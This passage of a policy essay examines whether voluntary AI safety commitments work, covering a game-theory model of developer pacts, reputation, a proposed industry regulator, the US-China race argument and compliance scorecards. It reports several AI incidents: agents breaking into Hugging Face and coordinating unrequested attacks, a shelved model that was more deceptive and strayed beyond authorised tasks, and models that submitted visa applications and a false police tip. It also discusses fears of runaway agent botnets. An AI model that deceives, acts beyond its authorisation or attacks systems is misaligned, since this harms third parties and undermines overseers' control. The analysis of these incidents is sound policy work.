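This argument assumes that a developer gains by going Fast. A defender of voluntary commitments could reply that a reckless company risks its own ruin, and that a careful estimate of this risk would lower the 63. If it falls below 50, two developers who trust each other can keep to Safe without any penalty. The most important disagreement here is probably over how much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on the company that caused it. Pascal thinks most of it would fall on other people.

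### A pact that developers may refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to test more thoroughly the idea of a pact that binds only if everyone involved agrees. In the model, two developers race to finish a project over about a hundred rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them, which costs nothing and in the main example makes it 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

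Because the prize is so large, whether two developers are better off careless depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster. Two careless developers share the prize just as two careful ones do, and they reach it 1.5 times as fast, but they keep it only if they avoid disaster. Carelessness is therefore better for the pair if 1.5 times the chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1, which means the chance of disaster is below about 33%. In general, if carelessness multiplies speed by s, the threshold is 1 − 1/s.

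Each developer still has an incentive to be careless well beyond that point, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, and carelessness keeps spreading until the chance of disaster reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. The model shows a need for governance between 33% and 78%, where developers would do better as a group by taking precautions but mostly skip them.

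Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact to take precautions, which takes effect only if both agree. A developer can stay out and openly race without precautions, stay out and take precautions, join and keep its word, or join and cheat. Punishment slows down developers that cheat. In one version, the betrayed partner does the punishing, which also slows it down, and some developers that keep their word leave the punishing to others. In a second version, an outside institution does it. A developer that never joined can race carelessly without being punished.

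At low risk, developers who openly refused to join a pact came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, those who joined, kept their word and punished cheats did best. At higher risk, developers took precautions without a pact. Han and colleagues compared this with a system that punishes anyone who is careless, whether or not they have made a promise. When punishment was severe and punishers lost little by imposing it, that system suppressed carelessness even at low risk, where carelessness counts as beneficial innovation in the model. When punishers lost a lot, much carelessness survived in the middle range. The pacts did better in both cases. But when the chance of disaster was 75% or 90%, developers mostly behaved safely under either system.

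Voluntary pacts work better than regulating everyone mainly when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is, because a regulator that did know could limit punishment to cases where carelessness does harm. Han and colleagues think regulators are unlikely to find out in time, since the effects of a new technology often become clear only once it is so widely used that it is hard to control.

The paper's pacts are voluntary only until a developer joins, though its title might seem to favour the defenders of today's commitments. Han and colleagues describe the sanction as "essential to ensure beneficial outcomes". When punishing hurt the punisher too much, some of those who had joined cheated. When the institution's penalty was half as large, its results in the middle range were weaker.

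In the main version, a developer also drops its precautions if its rival refuses to join. Outsiders then can't exploit a member's caution, which is why the conditional pact works in the smaller game above. Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety in a variant where these developers stay careful even if their rival refuses. The actual signatories have not threatened to drop their precautions if rivals refuse to join, though the escape clause Karnofsky suggests for if-then commitments comes close to such a threat.

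The model leaves out several things that matter for frontier AI, the most serious being harm to anyone other than the developers. A disaster in the model ruins only the careless company, so a one-in-three chance of catastrophe can be acceptable in exchange for speed. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, most of the victims would have had no share in the prize. Any allowance for them would lower the 33% threshold, perhaps to a tiny fraction of that, and remove much of the case against punishing everyone.

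The model also includes, by assumption, most of what the critics find missing: clear safety standards, punishment that reliably reaches developers that violate them, and an existing institution to impose it. Han and colleagues accept that in a global race this institution would probably have to be international. The model has only two developers, and earlier work on the same model found that as more join the race, the range in which they take precautions voluntarily disappears.

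### Reputation in place of a fine

Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's reputation could serve as the punishment, and defenders of voluntary commitments rely on the same idea. A reader who had thought about such commitments in other industries made the case in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The reader agreed that law would be much stronger but called it an oversimplification to say that companies can break promises without serious repercussions. Besides the loss of trust, the reader listed liability for deceptive advertising and, at publicly traded companies, for misleading shareholders. Large organisations also find it easy to create teams and procedures but much harder to remove them.

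In the game, a loss of customers and staff worth 20 has the same effect as a fine of 20. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect even without an outside audience. Suppose that A and B play repeatedly, and that if either goes Fast, the other goes Fast in every later round. A gains 13 by cheating once (63 − 50) and then loses 15 in each round that follows (50 − 35). The threat deters A from cheating if, after every round, the chance of another is at least 13/28, or about 46%. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and watch each other closely, so on these numbers a promise could hold without a regulator.

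If cheating is hard to see and B needs two rounds to notice it, A gains 13 twice before the losses begin, and the required chance of another round rises to about 68%. Skipped safety work inside an AI company can stay hidden for much longer than a release cycle. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The public learned of the ignored concerns at the end of September, and only because the newspaper had seen company emails.

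Reputation is also weakest near the end of a race. A developer that expects its next model to give it a lead nobody can close has no later punishment to fear and little to lose from its rivals' distrust. Many people at the leading companies believe something like this about advanced AI, which would make their promises least reliable for the models that worry critics most. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary competitive business, with many more rounds of competition to come, has good reason to put more faith in reputation.

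In the repeated game, the punishment can also endanger the public, because B punishes A for cheating by abandoning its own precautions. The threat may deter A, but if it fails, the public faces two reckless developers. A fine or a loss of customers would punish A without making B reckless. But customers mostly buy a model because it is useful to them, and the people a dangerous model endangers may not be customers.

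Two of the deterrents on the reader's list, the penalties for deceptive advertising and for misleading shareholders, are legal ones that require an agency or a court to act, so they aren't evidence that promises work without enforcement. The deterrent that holds up best against these objections is the difficulty of undoing what a company has already built. A developer with a large safety team and settled release procedures would need time to dismantle them and would face an internal fight, even if no journalist was watching. In the game, this reduces what the company gains by going Fast. It protects a promise only after the company has spent money on keeping it, so outsiders have reason to ask about staff and budgets as well as principles.

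Employees can also punish a company for breaking a promise by resigning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and said that the builders of AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", The News International reported. The White House accord followed within the month, but so much else was happening by then that it is hard to credit any one resignation. Whether companies have kept their promises under such pressure has to be judged from their conduct.

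### An industry body with powers

Some people who want enforcement would let the industry do part of it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US securities brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN reporting that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

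FINRA has all four parts of enforcement. It writes detailed rules, examines its members, fines them and can expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. Federal law also requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. An AI version without that requirement would be another agreement that a reckless developer could refuse to sign.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the companies' proposal "obviously self-serving" but argues that the standards could also be made to serve the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July, argues that such a regulator's success will depend on the details of its design. One of its contributors, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, returned to the subject after the accord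 in the Council's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He accepts that self-regulation can be effective but thinks that safety and public trust also require government involvement.

The present arrangements are not even self-regulation in this sense. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* points out that the 2026 executive order allows some developers to give the government limited access to their models for a short time before release, but does nothing to encourage an independent industry regulator. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in promoting them, but its description of the order is accurate.

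Relying on a government agency also has risks. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, describes a slow and divided Congress and recent Supreme Court decisions that have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules. An agency with a duty to act might therefore spend years in court before it could punish anyone. The article instead suggests self-regulatory organisations with the federal government as a backstop, which is close to what Hassabis proposed.

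The Center for AI Safety suggests that governments could also place legal duties on the companies that design and make advanced chips and on those that rent out computing power, because anyone who trains a frontier model needs many of these scarce chips. Such duties could affect a developer that had refused every pact, as long as it depended on suppliers within the government's reach.

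## The case that restraint at home leaves adversaries free

In the game with an outsider, a signatory that keeps its promise falls far behind its unbound rival. Many people in Washington see American developers as the signatory and Chinese developers as the outsider. They conclude that any restraint on American or allied companies, whether voluntary or imposed by Congress, makes those companies lose ground because Chinese developers keep working.

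President Trump is the most prominent person to hold this view. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Two weeks later, hours before he dined with Amodei, Trump summed up his position as "Let's go and let's win", which Constantin (2026) used as a title.

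By then the view had already changed American policy. A draft executive order of May 2026 would have required developers to submit their models for government review 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. AI companies had argued that mandatory testing would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms with no equivalent requirement. Under the order Trump signed in June, the government can ask for up to 30 days' access, and companies can decline. The Next Web attributes the change to Silicon Valley and a pro-industry faction in the White House, but names no official or company.

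Some analysts thought even the later arrangements went too far. In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, warned that such limits could "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing competing models and selling them abroad.

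### Four premises

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, gave one of the fullest statements of the argument. They were writing about international agreements, but their reasoning applies to domestic rules and company promises too. It needs four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close enough behind that a delay could cost the United States its lead.
2. They will not slow down if American developers do.
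3. Being ahead makes a country safer or more powerful.
4. Restraints cost American developers a significant amount of time.

The first premise is in tension with some of what its supporters say. Trump told an audience on 29 September that the United States was "leading by a lot", NPR reported, and a country with a very large lead can delay somewhat and still be ahead. The argument works best if the lead is big enough to be worth defending but small enough to lose. That is probably the case, since most estimates put the lead at months rather than years.

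McBride and Thierer support the second premise mainly by arguing that compliance is hard to check. Nuclear weapons need scarce and bulky components, which inspectors can look for. To check an AI system, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are unlikely to grant. McBride and Thierer add that states cheat when their security is at stake, and that China had recently declined to endorse even a nonbinding text on military AI. They conclude that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

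The reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown gave this argument some support. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American containment strategy and that European governments ruled out halting AI. But the state media were responding to an American executive who also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, not to an offer from the American government. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. The agreement commits neither side to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything because his country was leading. As long as he rules out any slowdown, nobody will learn how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down together.

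The third premise comes in two versions, one about American power and one about safety. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, argued in Senate testimony in December 2025 that American military, intelligence and economic leadership might depend on winning at the frontier. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump expected winning to help address AI's risks.

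Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the United States would be leading in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Military drones need minerals, components and engineers as well as good software. A lead would matter if, for example, one side could attack the other's infrastructure and the other could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, but a higher place on a leaderboard doesn't establish that either side could do this.

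A large lead might be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level general AI. They would be trying to strike before the advantage became permanent. The premise also assumes that the leading country controls what it has built, which is harder to take for granted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

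### How much time a restraint costs

The fourth premise depends on the type of restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers lead by eight months. A mandatory 90-day review might delay each release by three months, leaving them five months ahead in what customers can buy. Developers could train the next model while officials reviewed the last one, so the delay would stay at three months for each later model.

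A limit on the speed of development would reduce the American lead far more than testing before release would. If a rule holds American progress to 80% of its former pace and Chinese developers keep up the old pace, an eight-month lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and is gone after 40 months. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against speed limits than against testing, although the companies used it against testing in May 2026. A delayed release can still lose sales abroad, as Stratfor feared, and those sales help pay for the next model.

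The strictest American measure so far caused little delay. In June 2026 the government used export control law to ban Anthropic's two most advanced models for "a couple of weeks", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). That is a small part of a lead measured in months, though a similar ban on every new model would do more damage.

### The dispute over slowing down

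At the start of 2026, Amodei agreed with most of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Quartz (2026) reported that by June his company, Anthropic, wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

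The Hugging Face break-in won over some of Amodei's competitors. Sam Altman paused OpenAI's model training and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

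On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

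Amodei's plan would not stop companies from training models. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors who coordinate may break antitrust law. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

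Altman and Elon Musk of xAI agreed publicly. Garekar also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that all of them need, disagreed. Trump phoned Huang during a conference on 14 September and told the audience that the fears were "a hoax".

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. But Sacks also wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. This fits poorly with the argument that restraint helps China, because a laboratory that slows down by choice loses as much ground to China as one that is ordered to. Sacks seems to object mainly to compulsion. A company that followed his advice could also lose ground to its American competitors, which is why Amodei wanted the companies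 to act together.

Both supporters and opponents of restraint have interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race Anthropic was winning, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) noted that the industry had used competition with China for years to avoid regulation.

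On the day of the White House accord, Altman said OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He still wanted developers to slow down enough to proceed safely, and proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how fast it must move to do so.

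### Two conclusions from the same premises

Trump and his supporters conclude that the United States should drop the restraints. Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts on the question in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. McBride and Thierer are more moderate, and consider talks with other countries wise, but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept formally binding limits on its own industry.

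Others accept the four premises and want to keep the restraints while slowing China down. Their main tool is export controls on the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Harvey reports in *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (2026). A second tool is preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic hopes that such measures will give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and spare them a "neck-and-neck race" with the Chinese Communist Party. Proponents also want better security and negotiation.

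On this view, the lead gives American companies time to spend on safety. Bauschard reports Amodei's rule that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the party. If they slow down more, Amodei fears, those projects could pull ahead and "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". In the example above, chip controls that also slowed Chinese developers to 80% of their former pace would preserve the American lead.

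The rule limits how much extra time Amodei can get. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is shorter than a year, American companies cannot gain that much time on their own without falling behind, so the rest has to come from chip controls or an agreement with Beijing. The controls may also hinder an agreement, because they make it easier for Chinese officials to see any proposed slowdown as containment.

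The premises don't determine which conclusion is right, because none of them concerns the danger of American AI to Americans. Someone who thinks that danger is a hoax has no reason to give up any of the lead for safety, while someone who expects a serious accident within a year has good reason to give up most of it.

### What critics reply

Some critics doubt that going faster extends the American lead as much as it seems to. Chinese developers can distill American models or copy published methods, so American progress also speeds up theirs. Amodei accepts part of this argument and wrote in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If half of Chinese developers' progress came from copying, a three-month American slowdown would delay them by about six weeks. The eight-month lead would then fall to six and a half months instead of five.

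Defenders can answer that the remedy is to prevent the copying. A company can hold a lead inside its own laboratory without selling its best model to everyone. But that would mean restricting release, which many defenders oppose, and giving up the foreign sales that Stratfor wanted to protect.

Some promises also hinder adversaries directly. The 2023 promise to protect unreleased weights, for example, makes it harder for a Chinese laboratory to steal a model instead of training its own. Most defenders of the argument would gladly keep this promise, and can say they object only to limits on building and releasing models. But security promises and limits on development are hard to separate in practice, because an if-then commitment can require a company to pause until its security is ready. A promise to keep weights from China can therefore slow the company in its race against China.

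The remaining reply is that the country that races may have the first accident. Trump answers that the things people warn about "won't happen". McBride and Thierer cited research that found AI unlikely to create new chemical or biological threats, but they wrote in January 2025, well before AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

Defenders can answer better by citing Amodei's own prediction that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. A botnet built by runaway agents could spread from any country, so American caution removes only the American share of the danger. If that caution also let less careful developers take the lead, the total danger could rise. That would justify limiting how far American companies slow down, but not skipping precautions they can take without losing their lead.

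## Whether signatories keep their promises

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that required little of them or helped to sell their products. Their record on promises that required time or money is shorter and more mixed. It is also hard to assess, because outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

The fullest study is by Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments: the original fifteen and Apple, which joined in July 2024. On average, the companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised.

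### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

The White House text is hard to score because it is vague. It commits companies to "protecting children", for example, without saying what would count. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the text. The promise on testing became three questions: whether the company had tried to make its own models misbehave, whether it had brought in outsiders to do so, and whether these tests had covered all the risks the text lists. Other promises became between two and seven questions each.

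The researchers then set out the evidence required for each mark. To get the mark for "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 counted as evidence, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so its score depended on what it chose to publish. For questions about a particular model, the evidence had to concern the company's flagship.

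Two of the four researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. On average, the two researchers initially disagreed on about seven of a company's 30 marks, so a gap of one or two marks between companies means little.

OpenAI scored highest with 25 marks, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The mean was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in the first version of the paper.

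The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, and the researchers suspect that the July signatories' businesses suited the promises better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what these companies would have done anyway. The study has no scores from before the promises, so it cannot show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior.

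### How OpenAI got 83%

| Promise | OpenAI's marks | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | 3 of 3 | |
| Share information about risks | 4 of 4 | |
| Secure model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Mark AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | |
| Report publicly on models | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
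| Research societal risks | 3 of 4 | An empowered trust and safety team |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| **Total** | **25 of 30 (83%)** | |

Some of these marks were harder to earn than others. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got one for giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before and after release. All sixteen signatories got one for belonging to a consortium run by the institute, though the researchers found no sign that members exchanged sensitive information there.

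OpenAI lost the mark on limitations because the report on its o1 model described several safety problems but did not give a full account of what the model did badly. It lost the mark on appropriate uses because its policies listed only what customers must not do. Both failings are fairly small, and a company could fix them with a few pages of text. The missing insider programme is more serious, since an employee with access to the weights could copy them. However, the researchers found only that there was no evidence of a programme, so one may still exist.

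The rubric gives every question the same weight, so public reporting is worth seven points and rewards for reporting flaws only two. If each promise counted equally, OpenAI would score 85%. Anthropic's 24 points include four for marking AI-generated images and audio, which the researchers awarded by default because its models produced neither. Without that promise, Anthropic would have 20 of 26 points (77%) and OpenAI 21 (81%).

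The researchers were also generous in crediting a constructive step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The researchers were stricter about the promise to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The average score was only 35%, although this looks like the easiest of the eight promises to keep. Amazon got no credit for selling AI services to drug developers, because the researchers regarded this as ordinary business. None of the sixteen companies earned the mark for helping citizens understand AI.

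### Security that nobody can see

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two marks out of three each.

The paper's results section gives a different average, 22.9%, and the difference seems to come from Palantir. The detailed tables give Palantir all three marks by default because it does not develop frontier models, while the abstract counts it among the companies that scored zero. The sixteen companies have 11 of 48 possible marks (23%) with Palantir's three included, and 8 (17%) without them.

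Both figures measure what companies publish about protecting their weights, not how well they protect them. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing, and a company can get full marks for a good policy that it ignores. Companies have a decent reason not to publish details of their defences, which could help a thief. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting committed them to publish anything. Some companies that scored zero also had little to protect. Wang and colleagues note that the promise to protect weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

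Still, at least one company had answered each of the three security questions without obvious harm, so the others could probably disclose more. The lack of disclosure matters for the argument about China because the promise to protect model weights is the one that most directly hinders a foreign laboratory, and outsiders have almost no way to tell whether companies are keeping it.

The results across all 30 questions fit the idea that companies keep promises when it suits them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every risk on the White House list, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. But companies may have kept promises without disclosing it, which could explain much of the same pattern, since they publicise their products more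 readily than their internal arrangements.

### The missing safety frameworks

Compliance with the Seoul commitments of 2024 is easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

Nine months after that deadline, eight of twenty signatories still had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The list had grown from the original sixteen. Most of the eight were not Chinese, but they included Zhipu, the Chinese company that signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI, two Chinese developers that joined later.

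This is the clearest breach on record, and it is hard to find anyone who faced consequences for it. In July 2026, reviewers were still urging Mistral, a Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework. Four months later, Mistral signed the Paris declaration.

Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published documents and found that the leading developers did not consistently beat other companies on governance, although Anthropic (49%) and OpenAI (35%) scored above Microsoft (25%) and Amazon (21%). One possible explanation is that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious documents more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company whose models are far from a dangerous capability can promise to pause on reaching it without changing its current work.

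### The grades of July 2026

The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is meant to measure quality as well as disclosure. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and included public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer gave a grade from A to F in each area, decided how to weight the indicators, and explained the grade in writing. The institute then averaged the grades on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

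The table includes two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers how seriously a company has prepared for the risk of losing control of very advanced AI.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
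| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | Yes |

Whether a company signed at Seoul is a poor guide to its grade. Alibaba did not sign but did better than xAI and Mistral, which did. The reviewers found that xAI had a framework but no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which is central to what the Seoul signatories promised.

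These grades depend more on judgment than Wang and colleagues' scores do. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. A panel that thought the danger smaller would presumably have given higher grades. But both exercises put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, despite using different methods and evidence from different years, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades.

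The reviewers also recorded some improvement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, though some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The Future of Life Institute connects this activity to approaching deadlines in American and European law, so the improvement is weak evidence of what voluntary promises achieve on their own.

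### When a company holds back

Scorecards mostly reward documents, which are easy to produce. A better test is whether a company gives up something it wants. Two cases from 2026 suggest that leading developers sometimes do.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations for securing their own software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. A review that June by Epoch AI, a research organisation, confirmed the leap in exploiting software flaws, where the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had therefore held back a model that was well ahead of expectations and that many customers would have paid for.

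The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that diverted some requests to a weaker model. (Three days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, for reasons unrelated to any promise.) Anthropic's handling of the release was close to what an if-then commitment requires: it found a dangerous capability, limited access, built a safeguard and then widened access. During those two months, it gave up general sales of an unusually strong model.

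Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

This is stronger evidence than the Mythos case in one respect, because OpenAI was behind its competitors and gave up a release while they kept selling their models. Anthropic could wait more easily because its model was ahead of the trend. But the timing makes OpenAI's decision harder to interpret. It shelved the model two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a day before its president went to the White House to sign a safety accord, when releasing a deceptive model would have been bad for business. OpenAI released a successor,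 GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay again lasted only weeks.

In a smaller example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the first days of December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and withheld their methods. At a meeting with the White House task force, officials and companies agreed that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. This is roughly how the 2023 promise to share information with governments should work, though a company gives up much less by withholding an attack method than by withholding a product.

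Developers will accept a delay of weeks, and in one case about two months, on the basis of their own tests or judgment. No public case shows a developer giving up its competitive position for a year, the kind of sacrifice that the strictest promises might one day require. The public also hears about the restraint that companies announce, but has no list of models that failed a test and were released anyway.

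### Ignored warnings and late reports

The case that most damages OpenAI's reputation for caution came before the shelving. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, months after OpenAI had reportedly ignored staff warnings about security. According to Duball, company emails that came to light on 29 September also show executives calling for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

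If that account is right, OpenAI saved time on a precaution, as the game in which careless developers win would predict. It is hard to identify a promise that it broke. The testing regime in the 2023 White House text applies to "all major public releases of new models", and these agents had not been released to the public. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". A critic could fairly call the conduct reckless and still fail to prove that it breached either text. The Joint Commitment, which OpenAI signed on the day the emails became public, was the first of the American texts to cover models that break into other systems, even during training.

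Less than two years earlier, Wang's team had given OpenAI a score of 83%. What happened later doesn't make that score wrong, since the researchers were measuring something else and had stopped collecting evidence in 2024, but anyone who took it as a forecast of careful conduct would have been misled. Of the points OpenAI missed, the one on giving safety staff resources and authority now looks the most relevant, though it concerned trust and safety teams, which usually deal with misuse by customers.

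In 2026, Anthropic was slow to report incidents involving its models. On 9 October it disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one July case, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the effects as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

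*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in another incident, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, and that this led to the White House task force's first "action". Days later the task force was telling all the laboratories to report such incidents. It had to ask because no earlier promise had set a deadline. In 2023 the companies had agreed only to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments".

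Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for sharing information because it belonged to industry bodies and had an arrangement with the US AI Safety Institute. Those channels existed, but the scoring could not measure how quickly the company would use them to share embarrassing news.

In Anthropic's defence, the public knows about many of these actions because the company investigated and published them. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to disclose and might have seemed safer. Any system that relies on self-reporting has this flaw, which gets worse if the press and officials punish disclosure more than silence. Employees could report some of what their companies don't, but companies can make that difficult. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermined a whistleblowing policy they otherwise thought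 reasonable.

### Exit clauses

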